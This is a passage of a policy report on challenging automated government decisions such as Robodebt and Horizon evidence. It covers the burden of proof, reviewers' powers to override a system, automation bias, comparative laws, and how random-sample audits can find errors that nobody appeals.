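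The government is right that dishonesty was part of the problem, but the presumption made it easier to get away with. A prosecutor who must prove reliability has a reason to ask for the fault log, which then gives the defendant something specific to question. The proposal by the barrister Paul Marshall and others, published by IALS, therefore focuses on disclosure. The party relying on the records would first hand over documents such as known-error logs and system audits. If these revealed a problem, or the party couldn't supply them, it would have to prove that the particular record was reliable.

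Both section 69 and the presumption are poorly suited to machine learning. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in policing and justice, considers them outdated for systems that produce probabilities. In the example above, the program was working as designed when it wrongly flagged 4,900 people, so proving that it was "in order" would not make any of those flags more likely to be right.

### Reform in 2026

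The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sought views until April 2025 on the presumption that computers work correctly. According to Computer Weekly, Sarah Sackman, the minister responsible at the time, said that a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate people's lives. No reform had followed by the time the Lords debated the subject in early 2026.

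Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, first proposed restoring section 69, and *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the legal charity JUSTICE, supported the proposal. Levitt objected that the restored section would cover text messages, emails, medical records and driving-licence printouts, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for a narrower rule on convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence.

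In March, Chakrabarti proposed a more flexible version. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, read out the minister's comparison with other countries: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. According to Westminster Brief, he pointed out that these countries' criminal courts had not stopped functioning. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of court.

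Those changes are modest. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the draft rules would promote compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. One of those conditions, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, expressly preserves the presumption that a device has been properly set or calibrated. The committee worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. It approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue.

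The next set of rules, Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October. It did not amend the part on hearsay, where the changes would go, so the presumption remained in place. Court rules may not be able to remove the presumption at all, because it is common law. In the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), members agreed that rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter of common law.

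All of this concerns criminal trials, but most automated debts go to civil courts or tribunals. Arbuthnot asked the minister to consider the civil rules as well. Even without a legal presumption, the members of a tribunal can wrongly assume that a printed calculation is correct.

### Getting hold of the evidence

Baroness Kidron, another supporter of the amendment, asked in the March debate how someone could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament). In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) builds a theory of contestation around this problem. Researchers and legislators have mostly tried to give people explanations, but a person told that their risk score was 0.73 still can't check whether it is right. Stewart distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail. Two of the examples in the table are Stewart's, and the others come from cases described earlier.

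| Type of failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A Robodebt notice didn't show how the department had calculated the debt | Explain the decision |
| Explanation without evidence | Castleton knew about the shortfall but couldn't see the fault records | Give access to the evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | Create a right of appeal |
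| Forum without standards | Tribunal members disagreed about averaging because they hadn't seen earlier rulings | Publish standards and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but doesn't update its record | Require correction |

Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including government benefits, employment and criminal justice. Of these, 120 had ended. Challengers won 101 of the 109 ended cases in which they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, but only one of the 11 in which they had none. In that one, a California case about unemployment fraud, the state reversed mass lockouts because of public and political pressure. Detailed explanations made little difference. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

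These figures don't show that access causes people to win, and Stewart doesn't claim they do. Lawyers often turn down cases they can't prove, and challengers with strong cases may be more likely to obtain disclosure. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded "partial access" if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a well-argued case could count as one with access. One person did all the coding, and two of the tables disagree slightly about how many challengers lost.

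Cases in which the challenger had no access to the evidence were also more often still unresolved (17 of 28, compared with 31 of the other 140). Arguments over disclosure may have delayed them, or many of them may have been so recent that the challengers hadn't yet had time to obtain the evidence.

As a remedy, Stewart proposes a right to test the system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask to run up to 50 queries on the same version of the program, changing the inputs to see whether the result changed. The organisation wouldn't have to reveal its code. A large unexplained difference would be grounds for an appeal, and if the organisation hadn't kept the necessary records, the burden of proof would shift to it. For fraud detection, only licensed representatives could run the tests, since open access might teach people how to avoid detection.

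This would have helped Ines a great deal. She could have deleted one spelling of her employer's name and seen the $4,200 debt disappear, perhaps on day 30 instead of day 402. It would have helped Castleton less, because intermittent faults and remote changes may not recur in a test, so he needed the logs. Testing also doesn't help people who don't know about the debt or can't tell which input to change. An agency could run the obvious tests itself before sending the letter.

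### What only the individual knows

There are good reasons not to make the agency prove everything. The person often has the only payslips, and may be the only one who knows who lives in the house or whether a partner has moved out. If the agency had to find this out without the person's help, it might have to question neighbours, landlords and former employers, which many people would find more intrusive than sending payslips themselves.

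An agency that can never draw a conclusion from missing records rewards people for losing them. Someone paid in cash could refuse to answer questions and keep the money. It is also reasonable to expect people applying for a benefit to show that they qualify, because the agency knows nothing about them yet.

These arguments justify a duty to produce evidence. They are much weaker reasons for a duty to persuade, since a person can hand over everything they have and still leave the tribunal unsure. They also apply only to facts that the person knows better than the agency does. The agency chose the matching rule, and it can often demand payroll records from employers. Robodebt's designers left recipients to get those records, although recipients had no power to demand them.

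Cost is the agency's best remaining argument for making people prove the findings wrong. Suppose an official paid $50 an hour takes two hours to check each of the 6,500 flags in the example. The checks would cost $650,000. If the average real debt is $2,000, the 1,600 violators owe $3.2 million, and the checks are worth doing. If the average is $300, they owe $480,000, which is less than the checks cost. But making the people who received letters do the work wouldn't remove it. If each of the 4,900 innocent people spent three hours finding documents, they would lose 14,700 hours in total. When the checks cost more than the debts are worth, the agency should improve the program or ignore small mismatches.

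### Sharing the burden

In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords described a middle position. A man in Northern Ireland had claimed help with his brother's funeral costs. Whether he qualified depended partly on whether his other siblings, with whom he had lost touch, were receiving benefits. He couldn't find that out, but the department could check its own records. Baroness Hale called benefit decisions a cooperative process. The claimant must answer questions about matters he knows, and the department must ask the right questions and trace information available to it. If both do this, the burden of proof rarely matters. If a necessary fact is still missing, the decision should go against the side that could have supplied it.

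For a debt, this means the agency has to persuade the tribunal that the money is owed, while the person has to answer reasonable, specific requests. If the person refuses to produce a bank statement that they clearly have, the tribunal can infer that it would have helped the agency, but not if they never received the request. The word "reasonable" is the weakness of this approach, because a family that answered 65 of the 70-odd questions in HMRC's child benefit letter could still look uncooperative. The agency should therefore have to say which fact each document would settle.

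The burden of proof could also depend on how old the records are. Suppose 90 percent of innocent people can prove their earnings from six months ago, but only 30 percent can do so after five years. If all 4,900 innocent people in the example replied on time and had to prove their case, 490 would lose if the agency checked wages from six months ago, and 3,430 would lose if it checked wages from five years ago. A fair cutoff is the period for which the agency told people to keep their records, which under Robodebt would have been six months. For earnings older than that, the agency would need evidence from an employer or bank.

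Both sides can lose old records. Lord Beamish told the Lords about Capture, a program the Post Office used before Horizon and distributed on floppy disks. When he first raised it, the Post Office said it had no information about it. In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, brought on behalf of a woman who had already died (Parallel Parliament). If the party that chose the system can't show how it worked, it is hard to see why a conviction or a debt should rest on the system's output.

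A missed deadline could also shift the burden of proof to the agency. People might then delay on purpose, so the clock should stop during any delay they cause. Shifting the burden is milder than letting the person win automatically. If the agency could prove 80 percent of the genuine debts with independent evidence, shifting the burden would cancel about 10 of them a week in the overloaded queue, while automatic wins would cancel 50. The rule is harder to justify when the tribunal, not the agency, causes the delay. But the person didn't cause it either, and the government can at least give the tribunal more money.

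Whatever shifts the burden of proof to the agency, the agency must not be able to meet it by presenting the same match again. The US rule that requires evidence beyond a third party's report is a good model, but it should apply before the agency records a debt as well as in court. Otherwise it would not help the 1,960 innocent people who missed the reply date, most of whom may never appeal.

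## What must a reviewer be able to do, and what do current laws guarantee?

When Ines asked the agency to review her debt, an officer reran the calculation and confirmed the debt 75 days later. If the officer had done this overnight, Ines could have gone to the tribunal 74 days sooner, but the review would have been just as useless. A fast review corrects an error only if the reviewer can find it and has the power to change the result.

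### Aged-care assessors who can't change the result

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool is a clear example of people checking a computer's results without being able to change them. When older people want government-funded help at home, an assessor enters their answers into the tool, which uses fixed rules to assign each person a funding level, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs help. The tool allocates care and doesn't enforce anything, so its mistakes leave people with the wrong amount of help rather than a false debt.

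Assessors used to be able to override the tool. They lost that power on 1 November 2025, under a new Aged Care Act, although the government had decided on the change before its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Senator David Pocock asked health officials what the point of the assessors was if they couldn't override the tool and their written observations didn't affect its result.

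In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the law did not allow assessors to replace a result, even if they considered it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm earlier that month, but it wasn't clear whether outside experts could reproduce a person's result from it.

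It is also unclear how often the tool is wrong, because the Ombudsman didn't test this. The department cited 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 separate tests, each with its own error rate. If each test were right 95 percent of the time and errors were independent, all 11 would be right in 57 percent of assessments. This doesn't estimate how many results are wrong, since an error in one test may not change the funding level, but it is a good reason to let someone overrule the total.

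Aged Care Guide (2026) lists 541 review outcomes. Reviewers changed 132 decisions and upheld 92, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59 percent of the decisions they ruled on, presumably in some cases by correcting an answer and running the tool again. Rerunning the tool doesn't help someone whose answers are all correct but whose result makes no clinical sense, because fixed rules give the same result for the same answers.

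The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. A Senate committee called for a similar change in November (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government plans a narrower change, a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, at least 426 days after assessors lost the override. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney says the government's fix applies only to "clearly incorrect" cases. That wording sets a high standard of proof, because a reviewer who thinks a result is probably wrong would have to leave it in place.

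### A South African appeal with no new evidence

In 2020, during the pandemic, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays a small monthly sum to working-age adults with almost no income. People had to apply online, and the social security agency automatically checked them against government databases and bank records. It could refuse anyone whose account had received more than R624 in a month. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence.

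Suppose an applicant's sister sends her R700 towards a relative's funeral. The bank record is accurate, but the conclusion that the applicant has R700 to live on is wrong. A message from the sister would show what the money was for, but a reviewer who is allowed to look only at the original data will reach the same wrong conclusion, however quickly the appeal moves.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in favour of two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants. It held that the online-only application, the database and bank checks, the broad definition of income and the ban on new evidence in appeals were unlawful. Like the Australian tool, this system allocated money rather than recovering it, but an appeal against a data-matched debt would fail in the same way if the person couldn't submit new evidence.

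The government applied for leave to appeal the next month. In South Africa, such an application normally suspends the judgment. Suspensive effect can protect a person from a disputed debt, but here it helped the government by delaying the correction of rules a court had already found unlawful.

### What a useful review requires

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Carney, a former tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, explains that Australian law generally allows review only of a final decision. Robodebt officials sometimes avoided making one, which left people arguing with the department and unable to go to the tribunal. The algorithm that assigns unemployed Australians to levels of job support is also not open to review, even though people can lose benefits for not meeting the requirements of their assigned level.

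Carney would allow appeals against that algorithm's results but not against software that selects people for fraud investigations, because selection alone does no more harm than a human investigator's choice of whom to look at first. This is reasonable if an investigation follows. In Michigan, however, a computer flag became a fraud finding when the person didn't reply, and in Britain a flag was enough to stop child benefit. A better rule would let people challenge any flag that has consequences before an official has looked at the evidence.

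The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) describes Australian laws that treat a computer's decision as the decision of a named person, usually a minister or senior official. This makes clear whose decision an appeal challenges, but the named person may never have seen the case.

The reviewer needs to see the data the program used and the rule it applied. For Ines, this means the original payroll records with both spellings of her employer's name, because the total alone doesn't reveal the error. The agency also has to keep the version of the program that made the decision. If programmers have since changed the matching rule, running the current version could give the correct result without showing what caused the error.

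The person must be able to add evidence, and the reviewer must be free to accept it. The program's records may be incomplete, as with the sister's payment, or may describe the wrong period. An agency can reasonably ask why a document is late, but it shouldn't refuse to look at one that proves the debt is false.

A reviewer should be able to replace a decision, because a reviewer who can only send a case back depends on the original decision-maker to correct it. If that decision-maker is an unchanged program, it may repeat the error. Suppose each round takes 60 days and the program makes the same error three times before someone repairs it. The person waits 180 days even though every review met its deadline. The reviewer should also be able to order all the corrections that follow from the new decision. Otherwise the person has to request each one separately, as Ines did with her penalty and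 her credit record.

A legal power to decide differently has no effect if the software doesn't allow it. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an automated system that can suspend or cancel the benefits of jobseekers who miss requirements. In April 2022 Parliament made some cancellations discretionary, so an official was supposed to consider whether each one was justified. According to Carney, the department didn't update the system and the automatic cancellations continued. The department took ten months to pause them after recognising the problem.

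Finally, a reviewer who finds an error that could affect other people needs a way to report it to someone who must respond. Australia created such a route after Robodebt. The president of the Administrative Review Tribunal can refer a systemic problem to ministers, departments and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. Departments then have three months to tell the council what they have done. The tribunal can also send important cases to a panel of senior members, whose rulings other members must take into account.

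The tribunal made its first referral in December 2024, over how to apportion earnings between benefit periods. In March 2025, the council decided not to hold an inquiry. Carney praises the speed of the referral but notes that nothing guarantees a department will meet the three-month limit or fix the problem. A department could comply by reporting within the limit that it has taken no action.

British claimants fared worse with a similar problem. Universal Credit counts wages when people receive them, so benefit payments can swing sharply for people with irregular paydays. According to Carney, the government declined to redesign the scheme after adverse rulings, and successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. Reviewers usually can't make the government pay to fix a defect they have identified.

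### Do reviewers defer to the computer?

A reviewer with every necessary power may still accept the computer's answer too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, and much of the evidence comes from aviation and medicine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that was usually reliable but failed to flag certain events. They responded correctly to only 59 percent of those events, although the instruments showed what was happening. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events.

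Office workers reviewing a debt have more time than a pilot, but staff in real benefit offices have also rarely overridden a program's decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, each eligible for different help. Staff could change a person's group, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, they did so in 0.58 percent of cases.

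A low override rate can mean that staff defer to the program or that the program is nearly always right, so the agency also has to know how many results are wrong. If 5 percent are wrong and staff override 0.5 percent, they are missing at least nine out of ten errors, even if every override is correct.

Other studies suggest that deference is not inevitable. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. When advice contradicted other evidence, participants were no more likely to follow it from an algorithm than from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because an internal reviewer who defers to a colleague's finding is no more useful than one who defers to a program.

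*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline where call workers used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them an independent basis for disagreeing.

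Access to the evidence therefore affects how readily reviewers defer to the program, as well as how accurate they are. A reviewer who sees only a flag and a total can do little except agree. An agency could ask reviewers to work out what the person owes from the original records before showing them the program's figure. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for disputed cases. Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) also suggests that agencies consider not automating the review of decisions at all. Otherwise, one program could end up checking another's decisions against the same faulty data.

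### What current laws require

None of the general laws and policies in the table that cover automated decisions sets a fixed deadline for fully correcting a wrong decision. Some set deadlines for answering a request or acknowledging a complaint, but an agency can meet those without correcting the error.

| Law or policy | Status | Notice and explanation | Human review | Checks on the system | Time limit for correction |
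|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Depends on the law that permits the decision | Impact assessment for high-risk uses | None; one month to respond to a request, which can be extended |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties originally due August 2026; delay to December 2027 proposed | Yes, for high-risk systems | Overseers must be able to override the output | Testing, logs and monitoring | None |
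| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | New rules on automated decisions since February 2026 | Information about the decision | Yes, for significant, fully automated decisions | Impact assessment for high-risk uses | None; 30 days to acknowledge a complaint |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal policy since 2019 | Notice before the decision, explanation after | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Testing and monitoring, with outside review of higher-impact systems | None |
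| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply | Public inventory of AI uses | "Timely" review, where appropriate | Testing and monitoring of high-impact AI | None |
| Australia, current law | Disclosure duty begins 10 December 2026 | General statement in a privacy policy | Ordinary appeals | No dedicated body | None; three months to report on a referred problem |
| Australia, Chaney's bill | Introduced September 2026, not law | Public register and other transparency duties | Override for high-risk decisions and a right to review | Ombudsman oversees the register | Sponsor promises a "fast" review |

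The laws differ most in which systems they cover. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, but its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The American memorandum has a similar exclusion. Robodebt's averaging and Australia's aged-care tool would therefore probably fall outside both, even though simple rules caused the best-documented failures. Coverage under the GDPR, the British Act and the Canadian directive doesn't depend on whether a system learned its rules or a programmer wrote them.

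Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions made under a contract, with consent, or as permitted by national law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has an explicit right to human intervention and to contest the result. Most government enforcement falls under the national law exception, for which Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person and leaves the details to that law.

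An agency might also try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve automated decisions as a formality. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, holding that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The British Act addresses the same problem by requiring "meaningful human involvement" for a decision not to count as fully automated. It also allows fully automated decisions more widely than the old rules did, except where they use sensitive information such as health data.

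If Ines lived in the European Union, data protection law would let her ask the agency to correct the duplicated employer. Within a month, the agency would have to tell her what it had done or that it needed up to two more months. But correcting the record would not by itself cancel the debt that came from it, so the agency could delete the second spelling on day 50 and still be taking deductions from her wages on day 400.

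The AI Act is the most explicit about deference to a system's output. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Australia's aged-care assessors could not override the result. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but it doesn't create a tribunal that can decide their case again.

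Canada's directive covers simple rules as well as machine learning. Its requirements increase with the system's impact level, but the agency assesses that level itself by answering a questionnaire. Both the directive and M-25-21 are instructions from a government to its own agencies, so a person who receives a wrong decision may have no direct way to enforce them. M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, which leaves out most state-run systems, such as Michigan's.

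None of these rules settles who has to prove a disputed debt. The GDPR requires an agency to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully, but other laws set the burden of proof for the debt itself. A person could receive a notice, an explanation and a prompt human review, and still lose because they no longer have their payslips.

### Australia's unfulfilled recommendations

In July 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (Recommendation 17.1). It said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit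 automated decision-making, including its fairness and ease of use (Recommendation 17.2).

The Medical Republic quotes Chaney as saying that the government accepted both recommendations but has implemented neither. The Attorney-General's Department held a consultation in late 2024 and received more than 40 formal submissions. Carney criticises the department's discussion paper for ignoring how anyone would monitor or enforce the new rules. In July 2026 the government again promised a framework, this time led by the Attorney-General, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* also reports.

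In the meantime, Australia has a few separate rules on automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on how this should work in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026). Agencies will have to disclose that they use automation, but not how the system works. Under this rule, Robodebt recipients could have learned that a program was involved, but not that it averaged their income. A new provision for the national disability insurance scheme requires decision letters to state when a computer program made the decision. That is more useful, because few people read a privacy policy when they receive a debt notice.

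Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 to put both recommendations into law, though such bills rarely pass without the government's support. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to disclose where they use automation. Officials would have to supervise high-risk decisions and could overrule the computer, and people would have a right to a prompt review. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) adds that the Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. At least 23 agencies automate decisions, but only four explicitly say so on their websites.

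The bill follows a policy paper, Chaney (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, which proposes "minimal, risk-based compliance requirements" so that agencies can still benefit from automation. Carney opposes risk categories for welfare decisions. Apportionment errors produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments, but they were often small in any one fortnight, so an official might have classified the calculation as low-risk. An error of $3 a fortnight would add up to $390 in five years, and 100,000 such errors would come to $39 million.

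Carney's example is a strong argument against giving people fewer rights when a single decision looks minor. But requiring an official to approve every automated decision would remove much of the benefit of automation, and the official might approve nearly all of them. It would be better to guarantee a human reviewer with full powers to anyone who disputes a decision, whatever its risk category. In the earlier example of 10,000 notices and 600 appeals a week, officials would have to examine 6 percent of the notices. Risk categories could still determine which systems need a human check before they act.

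People can use that guarantee only if they know about it. Carney argues that an agency should tell people about automation as soon as they can act on the information, and again at each later stage, such as when it tells them about their right to go to the tribunal. He also wants unrestricted access to the algorithms used in welfare. If a supplier refuses to disclose its product, the government should build its own, even at greater cost. Secrecy is easier to justify for fraud-detection software than for a formula that calculates what someone owes.

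Carney doesn't think tribunals can handle all complaints about automated systems. Letting every appellant challenge a program's design could overload tribunals and strain the limits of their role. Robodebt also showed that few wrong debts reach a tribunal. He prefers to let people complain directly to the oversight body in Recommendation 17.2. He thinks the most promising model is the one proposed by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng. Their body would review individual cases, with automatic review in high-profile matters, and continuously monitor whether systems were working as intended.

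Such a body could connect two jobs that were separate under Robodebt, correcting one person's debt and finding out who else had the same problem. It would need the power to compel changes, because the Ombudsman had strong investigative powers during Robodebt and did not fully use them. It would also need a deadline, or people could wait as long for its answer as they now wait for the tribunal's, with the debt still in force.

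## How can audits find errors nobody appeals, and when should they stop a system?

Even a fast tribunal with full powers hears only the cases that people bring to it. Finding the other errors requires checking decisions that nobody has disputed. Auditors can do this by taking a random sample of all an agency's decisions and deciding each case again from the evidence. The agency also needs to set in advance the level of error at which it will stop the system.

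### What appeals can and can't reveal

In the running example, an agency sends 10,000 debt notices a week, of which 500 are wrong. Of the 600 people who appeal, 300 win, so the reversal rate is 50 percent. Suppose a second agency also sends 10,000 notices, but 2,000 are wrong and its recipients find it harder to appeal. Only 300 of the 2,000 people who receive wrong notices appeal, along with 300 people who dispute correct ones. Both agencies report 600 appeals and a reversal rate of 50 percent, although the second makes four times as many errors.

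If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_c}$$

where $e$ is the error rate, $a_w$ is the share of wronged people who appeal, and $a_c$ is the share of people with correct notices who appeal. An agency that knows only its reversal rate can't work out $e$. The 600 appeals prove that 300 notices were wrong and 300 were right. Nobody has checked the other 9,400, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3 to 97 percent.

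Appeal rates also vary too much between systems for one standard correction to work for all of them. They were about one in 1,460 for Robodebts, perhaps one in 370 for Australia's aged-care assessments, and 44 percent for British disability claimants whose award stayed the same after reconsideration.

Appeals are more useful for showing that a defect exists. One ruling that a method is unlawful can cast doubt on every decision made with it, and a run of reversals for the same reason is worth investigating.

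People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023) found that claimants tended to see an automated decision as an anomaly because it contradicted their past experience. Whether they got a legal remedy depended on their persistence when the cause was unclear and on whether they could bring a due process claim. First-time applicants have no past experience to compare with the decision. Hardly anyone appeals against an error in their own favour, although it may later become a debt.

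Some decisions can't be appealed. Australia penalises jobseekers through an automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework. Employment companies, known as providers, record a demerit when a jobseeker misses a requirement. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 51 percent of the 3,820 people assessed between July and September 2024 were not capable of doing what their provider had asked. They had no right to appeal the demerits or the assessment.

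Services Australia also routinely reviews alleged failures by people already facing penalties, even if they don't complain or appeal. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it reviewed 18,170 alleged failures and overturned 27 percent of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the jobseeker.

Appeals are also slow. If the first tribunal decisions arrive 40 weeks after a defect begins, the agency in the example has already sent 20,000 wrong notices. If auditors check a sample of the first week's notices and finish by the end of week 4, the agency has sent 2,000 by then.

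### Mashaw's case for managing quality

The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made the classic argument for looking beyond appeals in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) and developed it in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a book about Social Security disability claims. He argued that hearings, which lawyers usually try to improve to make administration fairer, do little for accuracy in a system that decides huge numbers of claims, because few people appeal and a ruling in one case rarely changes how officials decide the rest. Fairness therefore depends on managing the quality of ordinary decisions, which means measuring errors across all cases, finding their causes, and changing the agency's instructions, training or procedures.

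Mashaw was writing about human examiners, who often disagreed with one another. Managers can look for these disagreements and investigate them. A faulty program treats identical cases identically, so checking for consistency won't reveal the fault. Auditors have to compare its decisions with the correct ones, which takes more work. But each error they find is more useful, because the same fault has probably affected everyone with similar records.

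The main objection is that nobody gets a hearing from statistics. It doesn't help Ines to learn that 95 percent of notices are correct. She needs someone to look at her payslips, and she is entitled to that even if the agency has met its accuracy target. If auditors check 400 of the week's 10,000 notices, there is only a 4 percent chance that they will check hers.

A good audit result could hurt someone who appeals. A tribunal that knows 95 percent of notices are right may assume that this person's notice probably is too, even though half of the notices appealed in the example are wrong. Tribunals should therefore not treat an audit as evidence against an individual.

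But the objection doesn't help the 200 wronged people a week who never ask for a hearing. An audit may be the only way anyone discovers those mistakes. An agency needs both hearings and audits, and a good record on one shouldn't excuse a poor record on the other.

### Drawing and checking a sample

Auditors start with a complete list of the program's decisions over some period. The list has to include debts people paid without complaint, cases the agency closed, and appeals people abandoned. The auditors should draw a random sample themselves, because an agency that chooses the cases can leave out the awkward ones.

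The size of the sample depends on its purpose. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, each one drawn has a 95 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 59 decisions in a sample are right is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 percent. A sample of 59 therefore has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error. In general, if a share $p$ of decisions is wrong, a 95 percent chance of catching one requires

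$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

decisions. For an error rate of 1 percent, that is 299. With only 59, the chance of catching an error would be about 45 percent.

If auditors check 300 decisions and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three".

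Measuring the error rate takes a larger sample than detecting an error. If auditors find 20 errors in 400 decisions, their best estimate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent. For the agency in the example, that means 300 to 800 wrong notices a week. The margin of error depends on how many cases the auditors check and hardly at all on how many the agency decides, so 400 cases are about as informative for a national program as for a city's.

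Next, reviewers decide each case again without seeing the program's answer. If the program flagged every case under review, deleting its answer from the files won't hide it, so auditors should mix in cases the program cleared. Those cases also let auditors estimate how many violations the program missed. As in an appeal, reviewers need the original records.

Auditors won't be able to settle some cases because the person has moved or the employer has closed. Suppose that of 400 cases, 20 are wrong, 340 are right and 40 can't be settled. Leaving out the 40 gives an error rate of 5.6 percent. But people who are hard to reach may be more likely to have been wronged, so the auditors should report a range, here from 5 percent if all 40 cases are right to 15 percent if all are wrong, before allowing for sampling error.

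Finally, the auditors look for the cause of each error. If 12 of the 20 errors involve an employer listed under two names, the agency can search all its records for that pattern and list the people who may have false debts, most of whom weren't in the sample.

Government bodies already do parts of this. Specially trained staff from a separate team at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions review randomly selected benefit claims, according to the department's *Background information and methodology note*. The benefits measured in 2025–26 made up 91 percent of benefit spending. An agency could review debt notices the same way.

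According to Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*, the US Social Security Administration's inspector general checked enforcement decisions directly by taking a stratified random sample of 225 people whom staff had referred for possible sanctions. The auditors divided the cases into groups, drew from each, and found errors in 168 cases, or 75 percent. SSA OIG's *Audit Finds Errors in Administrative Sanctions and Benefit Withholding Process* (2026) attributes the errors to both staff and computer systems. The 75 percent figure counts mistakes in handling sanctions and recovering overpayments, so it isn't the share of people wrongly penalised.

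The American audit also came out very late, in June 2026. It covered referrals from June 2017 to May 2022, so even the newest case was four years old. An agency that wants to limit systemic latency has to take small samples every month, even if each is less precise than a large study.

### Measuring the slowest cases

Auditors should also measure how long errors last. Suppose that of 100 proven errors, 80 take 10 days to correct, 15 take 60 days and 5 take 600 days. The median is 10 days and the average is 47. The 90th percentile, the time within which 90 percent of errors are corrected, is 60 days. A reader given only these three figures could not tell that some people waited 600 days.

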